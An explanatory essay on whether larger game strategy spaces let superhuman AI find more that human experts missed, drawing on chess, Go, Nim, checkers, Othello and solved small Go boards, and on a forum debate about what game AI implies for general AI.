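# Does a larger strategy space let superhuman AI find more that humans miss? Evidence from chess, Go and beyond

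## The question: does a bigger game leave more for AI to find?

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked Go player in May 2017. Later that year DeepMind presented AlphaZero, which trained only by playing against itself and became superhuman (stronger than the best human players) at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. People had studied all three games for centuries, so comparing their play with the programs' play can show how much human experts had missed. Few other fields allow such a comparison.

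Superhuman AI seems to have found little that humans had missed in chess, but a good deal in Go, which is a much larger game. Some people therefore suspect that, in general, the larger and more open a problem is, the further a superhuman system can go beyond human understanding. If they are right, chess is a poor guide to what more capable AI would do outside games.

### The forum exchange

The suspicion came up in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, proposed using narrow systems (ANI, good at one task) as a preview of general ones (AGI) in *What can superintelligent ANI tell us about superintelligent AGI?* (2023). The post is a lightly edited excerpt from a longer essay, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, in which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated a 0.4% chance that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less.

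Sanders wrote that he would bet his life savings on AlphaZero winning a hundred games against all the world's grandmasters working together before they won one. But he was interested in how little else had happened. AlphaZero found no secret winning shortcut. It rediscovered openings that people had played for hundreds of years, and experts could follow most of its moves, though sometimes only after playing out a few variations. Human chess continued at much the same strength and in much the same style. By his account, the main lessons were to push the pawn on the board's right-hand edge a little more often and to worry less about giving up pawns to restrict the opponent's pieces. He compared this to Newton improving on the Greek philosophers' spherical Earth with an ellipsoid, when the Greeks already had roughly the right idea. Sanders thought engines likewise do what good players do, only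 "more effectively and more consistently", and he expected a general superintelligence, under the same physical laws as everyone else, to look similarly familiar.

Matt Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, was sympathetic but suggested that chess may be too constrained for radically new ideas. People often describe the space of strategies in Go as much larger, so Go could serve as a test. If AlphaGo Zero, the self-taught successor of AlphaGo, had found more that humans had missed, or more that they could hardly understand, that would suggest that superintelligence gains power as the space grows "more open and complex".

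Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on existential risk from AI, said that Go did look different. The best programs played openings that nobody used in 2015, including some that players had thought were bad, and people had since adopted them. He added that humans can still win with a large enough handicap, or by copying a program trained specifically to exploit the machine's weaknesses. In another comment he compared programs for games with increasingly rich strategy spaces, starting with a perfect tic-tac-toe program, which plays just as we would expect and which we can draw with, followed by AlphaZero at chess and then the top Go programs. Anyone who extrapolates from that series will reach a different conclusion from Sanders's.

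Filan was building on the bluntest reply in the thread, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI who calls the far end of such a scale a "rich domain". Yudkowsky thought it obvious that weaker minds are at a greater disadvantage in complicated and poorly understood domains. He argued that no superintelligence could beat a short program at tic-tac-toe, while present-day Russia could defeat the whole eleventh-century world with tanks, even though the people in both are the same species. He placed chess between those two cases, but much closer to tic-tac-toe.

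One commenter did not find this obvious. Extra intelligence might reach diminishing returns sooner in a complicated domain, which would make the weaker mind's disadvantage smaller. The commenter was also unconvinced by the tank example, since Russia would bring its entire economy along. Two hundred people with only modern knowledge might not conquer the eleventh century so easily. This objection weakens the analogy, which mixes intelligence with accumulated equipment, but it doesn't undermine the evidence from Filan's three games.

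### Chess and Go

Two players play chess on a board of 64 squares. Each starts with sixteen pieces (a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns), and they take turns moving one. Each kind of piece moves differently. A piece captures by landing on an enemy piece's square, which removes that piece for the rest of the game, so positions usually thin out as play goes on. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no legal move can save it. Often neither side can force checkmate, and games between strong players frequently end in a draw. Players measure material in pawns, with a queen worth about nine. They also study openings, the first moves of the game, from a literature that goes back centuries.

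Go begins with an empty grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on one of the 361 intersections, and stones never move after they are placed. Stones of the same colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the opponent captures the whole group by occupying every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins. White receives a few points for moving second, usually including a half point to prevent draws. Corners take the fewest stones to enclose, so most games start there. Over generations, professionals settled on standard corner sequences, or joseki, that they regarded as fair to both sides. But groups spread out from the corners, and a stone that looks idle on move 20 can decide a fight on the other side of the board a hundred moves later.

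A program that plays such a game, called an engine, combines search with evaluation. It tries a move, then the possible replies, then the answers to those, building a tree that branches at every turn. The tree soon becomes too large for any computer to search fully, so the engine stops at some point and estimates which player is ahead. Deep Blue's programmers wrote the rules for that estimate. In AlphaZero, a neural network makes the estimate and also picks out which moves to search further. AlphaZero starts with only the rules of the game and learns by playing itself. Training adjusts the network to better predict the winner and the moves the search favored, then the improved program plays itself again, over many millions of games.

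The strongest open engines now borrow from this approach. KataGo, the Go program that appears most often in later sections, also trained from scratch by self-play. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* reports that KataGo took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors to match ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, relied on a largely handwritten evaluation until 2020, when its developers added a neural network. If a program that has never seen a human game arrives at a human opening, that is independent evidence that the opening is good. The evidence is less independent when the engine's developers built in human chess knowledge.

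### How large the games are

Strictly, a strategy is a complete plan that fixes a move for every position a player might face. If a player can face N positions and has b legal moves in each, there are b^N such plans. For chess, N alone has about 45 digits. People who call one game's strategy space larger than another's nearly always have a simpler measure in mind.

State-space complexity is the number of legal positions a game can reach. The computer scientist John Tromp estimated it for chess by drawing random arrangements from a larger set of known size and checking what share were legal. He completed an exact count for Go in 2016. Game-tree complexity is the number of possible lines of play, which researchers usually approximate by raising the average number of legal moves to the power of a typical game's length. The usual inputs for chess and Go come from Victor Allis's 1994 doctoral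 thesis.

| Game | Legal positions | Legal moves per turn | Length in single moves | Lines of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | 9 at first, then one fewer each turn | 5 to 9 | 255,168 |
| Chess | about 4.8 × 10^44 (estimate) | about 35 | about 80 | about 10^123 |
| Go, 19 × 19 | about 2.1 × 10^170 (exact count) | about 250 | about 150 | about 10^360 |

All these measures put the three games in the same order, which fits Filan's series, but the gaps between the games vary enormously by measure. Go offers about seven times as many moves per turn as chess, but has more than 10^125 times as many positions. *Scientific American*'s *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* gives Go "around 300 times" the move possibilities of chess, which matches none of the measures in the table. Anyone extrapolating from chess to Go and beyond therefore has to choose a measure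 first, and nothing in the forum exchange settles which one to use.

Each count also includes much that matters little to players. Most legal chess positions would never come up in a sensible game, and most legal Go positions are random arrangements of stones. The average number of legal moves includes all the blunders, while a master seriously considers only a handful of moves. A count of lines includes the same position again for every order of moves that leads to it. It also depends heavily on the assumed length of a game, so going from 150 moves to 200 raises Go's figure from 10^360 to 10^480. None of these counts measures what one would most like to know before predicting how much human experts have overlooked: how many sound plans exist, how much they differ, and how hard they are to tell from unsound ones.

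### Strength, novelty and opacity

"Going beyond humans" can mean at least three things: strength, novelty and opacity. Strength means the machine wins more often. Novelty is how far its moves are from what experts had played or recommended before. Opacity is how hard an idea remains for experts to explain or reuse after they have studied it.

A machine can outperform people without finding anything they missed. A pocket calculator multiplies twelve-digit numbers faster and more reliably than any person, but its answers contain no new ideas and anyone can check them by hand. Chess has no example as clear, though Deep Blue comes fairly close. *Scientific American* attributed its win to sheer computing power. Its evaluation function encoded human judgement, and grandmasters chose its openings.

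A move can also be new without being hard for humans to understand. One of the openings in Filan's comment is the early 3-3 invasion, in which a player plays three lines in from both edges of a corner that the opponent has only just begun to claim. DeepMind listed it among AlphaGo's new moves and said it defied conventional theory. But human players adopted it, which they could hardly have done without some understanding of it.

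Much of the disagreement on the forum depends on which of these meanings a writer is using. Clancy's proposed test would count either missed ideas or baffling ones as a sign of growing power. But a program could produce many of both and be only slightly stronger than its opponents, or produce neither and win every game. Sanders set a low bar for understanding a move. An expert has to name pros and cons that make it a top candidate, but doesn't have to explain why it is better than the runner-up. By that standard, a grandmaster may "understand" a move he would never have chosen, even though winning depends on choosing good moves.

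### Headroom and the Elo scale

A machine's lead over people can be no larger than the gap between the best human play and perfect play, which never gives up the best result obtainable from a position. This gap is the headroom. In tic-tac-toe it is zero, because any attentive adult already plays perfectly. Nobody knows how large it is in chess or Go, because nobody has solved either game. Its size matters for Filan's series. If machines showed people less in chess than in Go, chess may have had fewer ideas left to find, or human players may already have had the right ideas but made many small errors in carrying them out. In the second case there would be a lot of headroom but little novelty, which is roughly Sanders's view.

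For strength there is a standard scale, the Elo rating. Suppose that one player's rating exceeds another's by D points. The stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw one half, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Sanders put AlphaZero at about 3500 and a grandmaster at about 2500. With D = 1000, the term 10^(−2.5) is roughly 0.003, and E comes to 0.997. Over a thousand games the grandmaster could expect about three points, for instance from six draws and no wins. (From the same ratings Sanders reasoned that the grandmaster should win reliably if AlphaZero began without its queen.)

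The formula can also convert results into rating differences, which gives a rough minimum for headroom. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* cautions that AlphaGo's victory in May 2017 did not by itself prove that the program was better overall than the top-ranked player. By October, however, DeepMind had a version that beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, which corresponds to a lead of about 360 points. If the May version was at least the champion's equal, the best human play in Go had at least that much headroom. Elo ratings can't measure how much more there was, because they compare players only with one another and not with perfect play.

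Using the scale also assumes that a single number captures a player's strength, which is not always true among top Go programs. In *CGOS source on github*, a thread on a computer-Go mailing list, David Wu (2021) described pairs of programs in which perhaps 30% of the games ran into one complicated joseki, the "flying dagger". The programs' preferences could happen to line up so that the same side repeatedly hit a blind spot there. Much of the rating gap between two such programs may therefore come from that one joseki.

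## Why size might matter, and why size alone is not enough

A larger game might hold more surprises because a person can examine only so many plans. People can cover everything worth considering in tic-tac-toe, but in a larger game they leave most plans unexamined, and some of the best may be among those. If so, a stronger searcher will find good plans that people never looked at, and it should find more of them in larger games.

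This works only if people search more or less blindly. Suppose good ideas are scattered at random among a game's N positions, and players have looked at n of those positions. They will have missed a fraction 1 − n/N of the good ideas, which approaches 1 as N grows. Chess is already very close to that limit. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) notes that Lichess, a free chess website, had hosted more than two billion games by 2021. At 80 single moves per game, two billion games contain at most about 1.6 × 10^11 different positions, or one in every 3 × 10^33 legal ones. If good ideas were scattered at random, chess players would have missed practically all of them, but AlphaZero rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries. People evidently generalise from the positions they have seen to those they haven't, and how well that works depends on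 the structure of the game as well as its size.

### Rich domains

Yudkowsky's idea of a rich domain takes into account structure as well as size. A domain is rich, relative to our own intelligence, to the extent that its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to find all the best ones by searching, and our knowledge of how it works doesn't let us easily rule out that some event will happen or that someone could achieve some goal. Tic-tac-toe may be rich for a four-year-old who has just learned the rules, and chess would not be rich for a mind that could search it to the end.

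Yudkowsky sketched an ordering that runs from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet to the real world. "Logical" means the abstract game, which consists only of the board and the legal moves. Real-world tic-tac-toe comes after logical Go because a player can also distract the opponent, bribe the referee or tamper with the board. Nobody can list everything such a player might do, even though the grid still has nine squares.

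The ordering therefore combines two kinds of change. From tic-tac-toe to chess to Go, the space gets larger while the rules remain fully known. The rules become uncertain only in the step from Go to the real world. In chess, the known rules make some goals easy to rule out. For example, a bishop that starts on a light square can never capture anything on a dark one. Few such guarantees exist outside games. Comparing chess with Go therefore tests the effect of a larger space but hardly tests the effect of uncertain rules, which makes it hard to extend any trend to science or politics.

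An agent in a rich domain may be cognitively uncontainable. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry for the AI alignment reference site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2015) used this term for an agent whose possibilities we can't all hold in our minds, so that we can't make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. For a novice, a top chess program is uncontainable on the board but not in the wider world, because the novice knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the pieces.

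An agent is usually unpredictable because it is smarter than the observer. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making that move. But the Arbital entry also allows for an agent that is unpredictable and worse than us. It might search a part of the space that people find hard to think about and come up with baffling strategies that mostly lose, so surprise alone is poor evidence of superhuman ability.

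A stronger form of uncontainability arises when the agent knows facts that we don't. Someone from the eleventh century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* connects this form with domains whose rules we don't fully know, which excludes chess and Go. A player who has a winning plan, however strange it looks, can try it against every reply they can think of and see who wins. Yudkowsky expected almost all real-world problems to be rich, or at least rich for all we know. We can't test that expectation with chess or Go.

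### Nim: more positions than chess, and one short rule

In the game of Nim, two players take turns choosing one of several heaps and removing one or more objects from it. Whoever takes the last object overall wins. With 20 heaps of up to 999 objects, each heap can have any of 1,000 sizes, counting zero, so there are 1000^20 = 10^60 positions, compared with roughly 4.8 × 10^44 in chess. With 57 heaps there would be more positions than in Go. If all 20 heaps are full, the first player has 19,980 legal moves, about 80 times as many as in a typical Go position.

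A single rule gives perfect play in every one of these positions. Charles Bouton, a mathematician at Harvard, published it in 1901. Write the size of each heap in binary and add up each column separately, without carrying. A column with an odd number of ones gives 1, and a column with an even number gives 0. Programmers call this operation XOR. A player who leaves the opponent with an XOR of zero after every turn will win. Take heaps of 3, 4 and 5:

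| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The XOR is 010, or 2. To make it zero, the player must flip just the twos digit of one heap. This turns 3 (011) into 1 (001), but it would turn 4 into 6 or 5 into 7, and players can't add objects. So of the twelve legal moves, only reducing the heap of 3 to 1 wins.

The rule works because a player who faces a zero XOR must make it nonzero, and a player who faces a nonzero XOR can always make it zero. Any move changes a digit in one heap and leaves the other heaps unchanged, so the XOR can't stay at zero. To bring it back to zero, the player finds a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and flips its digits in all the odd columns, which always produces a smaller number. The XOR is zero when every heap is empty, so the player who keeps leaving zero eventually takes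 the last object.

In Nim with 20 heaps, a player has to add up twenty numbers of at most ten binary digits, which a patient child could do on paper. Players who know the winning rule have no room to improve, but everyone else has plenty. Westinghouse exhibited a Nim-playing machine at the New York World's Fair, and only a few people beat it between May and October 1940, almost forty years after Bouton published the winning method.

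A large space makes good strategies hard to find only if it is also irregular, meaning that good play has no short description that is practical to follow. Perfect chess has a short description (search every line to the end and pick the best move), but nobody can carry out that search.

It can be hard to tell from a game's rules how irregular it is. Nim is an impartial game, one in which both players always have the same moves available. By the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in such a game is equivalent to a single Nim heap of some size, but working out that size may be extremely hard. In Node Kayles, the players take turns marking points on a network and may not mark a point next to one already marked. The game is PSPACE-complete, as Zhou and Riis (2022) note in *Impartial Games*, although its rules sound no more complicated than Nim's. This means that a fast general method for Node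 Kayles would also quickly solve many problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution.

Zhou and Riis mainly wanted to know whether a self-taught program would learn how to play Nim. They trained an AlphaZero-style program separately on games with five, six and seven heaps, starting from heaps of 1, 3, 5 and so on. These games have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess has. Because Bouton's rule gives the right answer for every position, they could check the network's evaluations exactly. With five heaps, it correctly told winning positions from losing ones about 90% of the time after 500 rounds of training. With six heaps it managed just over 60%. With seven it did no better than chance, and the moves it ranked highest were hardly better than random ones.

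Zhou and Riis attribute this to parity, whether a number is odd or even, which is hard for neural networks to learn. If one heap in a Nim position is hidden, the remaining heaps give no clue about who is winning, whereas the visible part of a chess or Go board usually still gives some, so a network can begin with rough correlations and improve on them. Chess occasionally has the same problem. In one endgame in the paper, which imitates a small game of Nim, the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open engine modelled on AlphaZero, put 50.4% of its probability on a losing pawn move. A search of a few positions corrected the mistake.

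The Nim program was small, and a larger one might do better. Still, it used a kind of network that does very well at chess, and it could not learn a rule that was simple for Bouton, so how irregular a game is, like how rich it is, depends on who or what is studying it.

### Spinning tops

Taken literally, the size of a strategy space is even less informative than the number of positions. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues at DeepMind (2020) calculated that tic-tac-toe has about 10^567 complete plans that differ in how they play. Nearly all of them are useless, and children still learn to play the game perfectly. It would help more to know how good and bad strategies relate to one another, and the researchers proposed a general answer.

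Some relations between strategies are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Others are cyclic, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, the strategies in games that people enjoy form a shape like a spinning top. Height represents transitive strength, and width represents the amount of cyclic variety among strategies of that strength. The shape is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is widest at medium skill, where different styles counter one another, and narrows again towards the strongest play.

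"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains enormous cycles of strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. If Black plays only on one half of the board and White only on the other, each has 180 points to fill, and the order in which a player fills them can carry about 1,000 bits of information. Two strategies can use their moves to identify themselves to each other, then look up in a prearranged table which of them should win, and the loser resigns. Since the table can contain any pattern of results, there is a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No human would play like this, but all these strategies count toward the size of Go's strategy space.

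The researchers measured the width in practice using Nash clustering. They first found a mixture of strategies that no opponent can beat on average (a Nash equilibrium) and grouped the strategies in it as the top cluster. Then they removed those strategies and repeated the calculation on the rest, down to the weakest. A large cluster means that a player at that level needs many different strategies to avoid exploitation.

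They tested nine games. Eight were small board games: tic-tac-toe, a version of it in which making a line loses, Connect Four, Hex on a 3 by 3 board, and Go and Quoridor (a game of racing and building walls), each on 3 by 3 and 4 by 4 boards. For each board game, they generated 2,000 players by varying the depth and random seed of search programs, and had some of the players try to lose. For the ninth, the video game StarCraft II, they used 900 agents from the training of DeepMind's AlphaStar. All nine games showed the spinning-top shape, but the tests did not include chess or full-size Go.

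The upper end may be narrow partly because of how the players were generated. Many of the search programs moved at random only when they couldn't search to the end of the game, so different random seeds produced many different weak players but fewer different strong ones. Some games also don't have this shape at all. In Blotto, each player secretly divides a number of units among several fields and tries to outnumber the opponent on as many as possible. Stronger play requires mixing more arrangements, so the clusters keep growing towards the top.

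Sanjaya and colleagues looked for the same shape in human chess, using game records from Lichess and an older server called FICS. They grouped players into rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and calculated how each band scored against every other. They then computed Nash clusters and counted cycles of three, in which band A outscores B, B outscores C and C outscores A. Both measures peaked at ratings of 1300 to 1700, where most players are, and were lower above and below that range.

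This support is weaker than it sounds, because each rating band combines many people who play in different styles. Where the data contained no games between two bands, the researchers filled in the score that the Elo formula predicts, which is transitive by construction. Such gaps are most likely at the extremes, where there are few players, so the method would tend to make both ends look narrow.

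The width of the spinning top depends on which strategies beat which, not on how unusual their moves look. If the top does narrow in chess and Go, fewer distinct styles survive at the highest level, and a superhuman engine may end up playing much as the best humans already do, which would fit Sanders's view of chess. But it could also play equally good moves that humans have overlooked. A perfect tic-tac-toe player can open in the centre or in a corner and draw either way. In a larger game, people might have spent centuries on one of two equally good openings without ever trying the other. The spinning top also doesn't show how far up it the best humans are. If Go professionals were further down than chess grandmasters, they would have had more to learn from engines.

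### Novelty that people can learn from

A plan that surprises people may teach them something or leave them none the wiser. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, build this difference into a definition. A system produces a series of artifacts, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a Go program, and an observer tries to predict the later ones from the earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if its output is both novel and learnable:

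- Novel: for every t and every T > t, there is some later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnable: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

An observer who stops watching will eventually meet artifacts that are harder to predict than any before, but watching for longer makes each artifact easier to predict.

Hughes and colleagues use the example of a noisy television to show why open-endedness requires both novelty and learnability. If the television always shows the same kind of static, the viewer learns the statistics of the noise and it stops being novel. If someone keeps switching to arbitrary new channels, the viewer keeps being surprised, but nothing is learnable because the old channels don't help predict the next one. Without the learnability requirement, a source of meaningless surprises would count as open-ended.

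The answer also depends on the observer. A mouse might find a new aircraft design novel but could never understand the principles behind it. A student of aerospace engineering could learn from it, and a superintelligent alien might understand it completely but find nothing new. For human Go players, AlphaGo's play is both new and learnable. During training it found moves that professionals would have thought unlikely, and it won games with them. People can improve by studying its play, but later versions still beat players who have learned from earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues think people can learn from AlphaGo's discoveries largely because people invented the game.

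Hughes and colleagues also consider how broad the domain is. Someone who reads ever more advanced Wikipedia articles on a narrow subject, such as elliptic-curve cryptography, will eventually understand them all and find nothing new. Someone who reads across the whole encyclopedia will run out of memory first, forget the earlier articles and lose the ability to follow the later ones. So a larger domain can supply new ideas for longer, but it can also lead to ideas that people can't use. Once people can no longer learn from a system, it stops being open-ended for them, and Hughes and colleagues warn that people can't give it informed oversight either.

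Learnability is roughly the opposite of opacity. If people still couldn't understand a program's ideas after long study, the program could pass Clancy's test, but it would not be open-ended for them, however often it won.

### Four explanations for the difference between chess and Go

Size is only one possible reason why engines overturned more human beliefs in Go than in chess. Irregularity, headroom and the amount of prior human exploration could also have produced this difference, alone or together. To tell these explanations apart, we have to compare their other predictions.

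If size is the reason, Go should have more missed ideas and a larger gap in strength than chess, since it is larger by every count. Shogi, whose counts lie between those of chess and Go, should have an intermediate number of missed ideas, and Go on a 9 by 9 board should have far fewer than on the full board. Nim shows that size isn't sufficient, but size might still matter among games with no short rule for good play.

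We can't predict anything about chess and Go from irregularity until we know which game is harder to sum up in usable principles, and that isn't obvious. Go has simpler rules, but its fights can spread across the whole board, while a chess position can depend on the exact square of one pawn. If Go is more irregular, its engines' new ideas should be a long list of exceptions that players find hard to explain or reuse. If players can instead absorb those ideas as a few new principles, then the old theory of Go was wrong in a fairly regular way, and irregularity is not why experts missed so much.

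Perhaps Go professionals were further from perfect play than chess grandmasters were. If so, the strongest engines should be further ahead of the best humans in Go than in chess. But this larger gap would lead to new ideas only if it came from professionals' mistaken beliefs, rather than from small slips like those Sanders sees in chess.

The remaining explanation concerns the players more than the games. By the time AlphaZero appeared, grandmasters had been learning from strong chess engines for about two decades, whereas Go players had no program that could match professionals until AlphaGo. Much of what players could learn from chess engines may therefore have already seemed like human knowledge. If so, chess engines should seem much more original compared with human games from before the 1990s. In Go, the new ideas should cluster where tradition had discouraged people from experimenting,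 for instance in joseki that nobody questioned. As Go players learn from their engines, the surprises should become rarer, even though the board stays the same size.

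## Solved games and endgames: what perfect play looks like

Comparing people with an engine shows only where they play worse than a stronger player, which may itself be far from perfect. In a solved game, researchers know the correct result and can check experts' beliefs against it. Most solved games are tiny compared with chess and Go, so they are a good place to look for results that surprised experts for reasons other than the game's size.

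A game can be solved to three degrees. An ultra-weak solution proves what the result would be with perfect play but needn't show how to achieve it. A weak solution adds a strategy that guarantees this result from the starting position. A strong solution gives the result of every position that can arise, including those that follow a blunder.

An ultra-weak solution may reveal little about how to play well, as the game of Hex shows. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two sides. Exactly one of them always succeeds. John Nash proved that the first player must have a winning strategy. Suppose the second player had one. The first player could then place a stone anywhere and follow that strategy as if moving second, because an extra stone never hurts in Hex. Both players would win, which is impossible. The proof holds for a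 board of any size, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards.

### Checkers: backwards from the end, forwards from the start

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Their computations had run since 1989, with one long break, and worked forward from the starting position and backward from the endgames.

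The checkers program used retrograde analysis, which works backward from the end of the game. A position with a single piece is a win for whoever owns that piece. The program then took every two-piece position and worked out which moves led to a one-piece position it had already solved, or to a repetition, which is a draw. It did the same for three pieces, then four, up to ten. The resulting database holds 39 trillion positions, each with a proven result. Checkers players must capture when they can, so games quickly reach positions in the database.

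They searched forwards from the starting position. Trying every line would have taken far too long, but a proof can skip most of them. Suppose Black already has a first move that draws, and the program is checking whether another would win. Once it finds one White reply that secures at least a draw, it can ignore the other replies, because the new move can't be better than the old one. With b moves per turn and a depth of d moves, this method, called alpha-beta search, examines only about b^(d/2) positions in the best case, instead of b^d. The forward search for checkers covered roughly 10^14 positions, or one in every five million.

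The result confirmed what grandmasters had thought for decades, that checkers is a draw. The researchers used a line from the human literature to choose where the program would start its search. When they compared the main lines of the proof with human analysis, they found only minor errors in the human analysis. Marion Tinsley, the best player in the game's history, had a near-perfect record, losing three games between 1950 and 1991, but his opponents could rarely exploit his mistakes.

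But the same database contains play that looks nothing like a human game. One position with ten pieces is a forced win that takes 279 moves, counting each player's moves separately. Schaeffer and colleagues expected that harder positions, whose lengths nobody had computed, might take even longer. Experts knew the correct result of the game as a whole, but that doesn't mean they could play every position in it correctly.

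Schaeffer and colleagues also distinguished a game's size from the difficulty of choosing correct moves. They rated checkers as moderate in size and high in difficulty, while every game solved before it was low in one or both. Go-Moku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, is huge but, like Nim, not especially irregular. A 15 by 15 board has up to 3^225, or about 10^107, arrangements of stones, far more than chess has positions. Victor Allis and colleagues nevertheless solved the game in the 1990s, because strong play consists largely of threats that leave the opponent one or two replies. The first player wins, as Japanese experts had long claimed.

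### Othello: a draw that players expected

Othello is the largest popular game with an announced solution. Players place discs on an 8 by 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of enemy discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour. Whoever has more discs at the end wins. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) puts the number of positions at about 10^28 and reports that perfect play leads to a draw. Takizawa called the draw "not surprising" because experts had already predicted it.

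Takizawa first had Edax, a leading Othello program, predict the result of all 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, counting symmetrical positions once. Edax spent ten seconds on each position, and longer where the result looked close. Takizawa then picked 2,587 of these positions whose predicted results, if all correct, would prove that perfect play ends in a draw. To check the predictions, a computer cluster solved about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares, searching roughly 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. All 2,587 predictions were correct. Apparently, a strong Othello program could already evaluate the opening very accurately long before its evaluations could be proved.

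The proof's correctness was less certain when the claim appeared. Takizawa released it as a preprint, and Yamana (2024), in the Japanese article *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, warned that nobody had refereed or replicated it yet. In *Othello is solved (weakly)*, a computer-chess forum thread started by ernest (2023), one reader worried that Takizawa's changes to Edax might let it skip lines that a proof must cover. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, first replied from memory, then read the modified code and approved it. He explained that the change affects how wide a range of scores the program considers in its preliminary searches, but not the final, exact search. Delorme was the person best placed to check the code, and his review is useful, but it is weaker evidence than an independent rerun of the whole computation. Takizawa published his code and data so that others could do that.

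People also disagreed about how surprising the draw was. *Othello. Solved* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity by someone who co-wrote an Othello program in the 1980s, calls it quite a coincidence that a lopsided game with so many possible final scores should come out exactly even. Yamana wrote that Othello players had treated the draw as practically certain. He didn't expect the solution to change how they play, because no one can memorise so many best moves.

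Takizawa said his result only just qualifies as a weak solution. His program never loses, but it may draw instead of winning when the opponent blunders. He proposed the name "semi-strong" for a solution that would also exploit mistakes, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) has since presented one for 6 by 6 Othello.

Experts were right about both checkers and Othello, but they only had to choose between a win, a loss and a draw. If the strongest players keep drawing, a draw is a natural guess, even without much understanding of why. Go gives a finer measure of expert judgment because perfect play has a margin in points.

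### Small Go boards: wrong by a point

*Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (Van der Werf and Winands, 2009) solves Go on boards of up to 30 points, except one long strip, for which it gives only a lower bound. On the 5 by 5 board, which has about 4 × 10^11 legal positions, Black opens in the centre and wins the whole board with perfect play. A good player can more or less confirm this by hand, because they only need to show that no White group can survive.

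The other boards follow no obvious pattern. Black takes the whole of a 4 by 7 board and wins by 28 points, but wins by only 4 on a 5 by 6 board, which has two more intersections. On boards one intersection wide, Black's margin repeatedly rises by one from 0 to 3 as the length increases from five, but this pattern breaks at length twelve. The margins for lengths five to twelve are 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2 and 2. Van der Werf and Winands found several errors in published hand analyses of some larger rectangular boards, regardless of the rules used.

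The 7 by 7 Go board has about 8 × 10^22 positions, more than 150 times as many as checkers, and people studied it for decades. The most thorough analysis came from Li Zhe, a Chinese professional, who concluded that Black wins by 9 points under Japanese rules, in line with most earlier work. *7x7 Go is weakly solved* (Huang, 2015) brought Li's analysis to the attention of Go programmers.

This was probably wrong by one point. KataGo's *7x7 Highlights and Discoveries* (2021) describes a White move missing from these analyses, in which White plays a stone that Black can cut off and capture. If Black does, White gains a new threat from a nearby stone, and Black has to answer it. If Black resists, a very complicated fight begins, and neither side seems able to improve on a Black win by 8. The move makes viable an early White connecting move that most human analysts had rejected.

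Under Chinese rules, the same discovery doesn't change the result, because these rules also count a player's stones on the board and Black makes up the lost point by playing last. So human experts were right about 7 by 7 Go under Chinese rules but wrong under the other way of counting, even though the game is practically the same. A similar mistake in checkers or Othello would change the result only if it was large enough to turn a draw into a loss.

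The evidence for the missed move was public for years before anyone put it together. Chou and colleagues included the critical lines in a 2011 paper on a search program but didn't draw the conclusion, and few Go players seem to have known of the paper. Japanese analysts knew of another good White move before 1990, but some later solutions left it out. Other moves that the program rates as perfect are ones that players learn to avoid as "bad shape", such as stones clumped in an empty triangle. Several of the finds were new but are easy enough to follow with diagrams.

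Perfect play can also leave a player several moves to choose from. In one position, the program rates twelve moves as equally good under Chinese rules. Li expects a vast number of perfect games on the full board, and asks whether they would differ in style.

None of this amounts to a proof for 7 by 7, and KataGo, though superhuman, evidently misses more as the board grows. The website for its opening books, which are large stored trees of analysed moves, compares three board sizes. On 7 by 7, the evaluations of the main early lines hardly changed while the book grew fiftyfold. On 8 by 8, several important lines flipped, including one that still looked balanced after millions of search steps but turned out to be lost. On 9 by 9, the outcome is unclear for some moves as early as White's first, and an expansion in February 2026 reversed the verdict on various lines a few moves in.

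| Game | Positions | Perfect play | What experts thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | 5,478 | Draw | Draw |
| Go, 5 × 5 | about 4 × 10^11 | Black takes the whole board | Black's win is checkable by hand |
| Checkers | about 5 × 10^20 | Draw | Draw |
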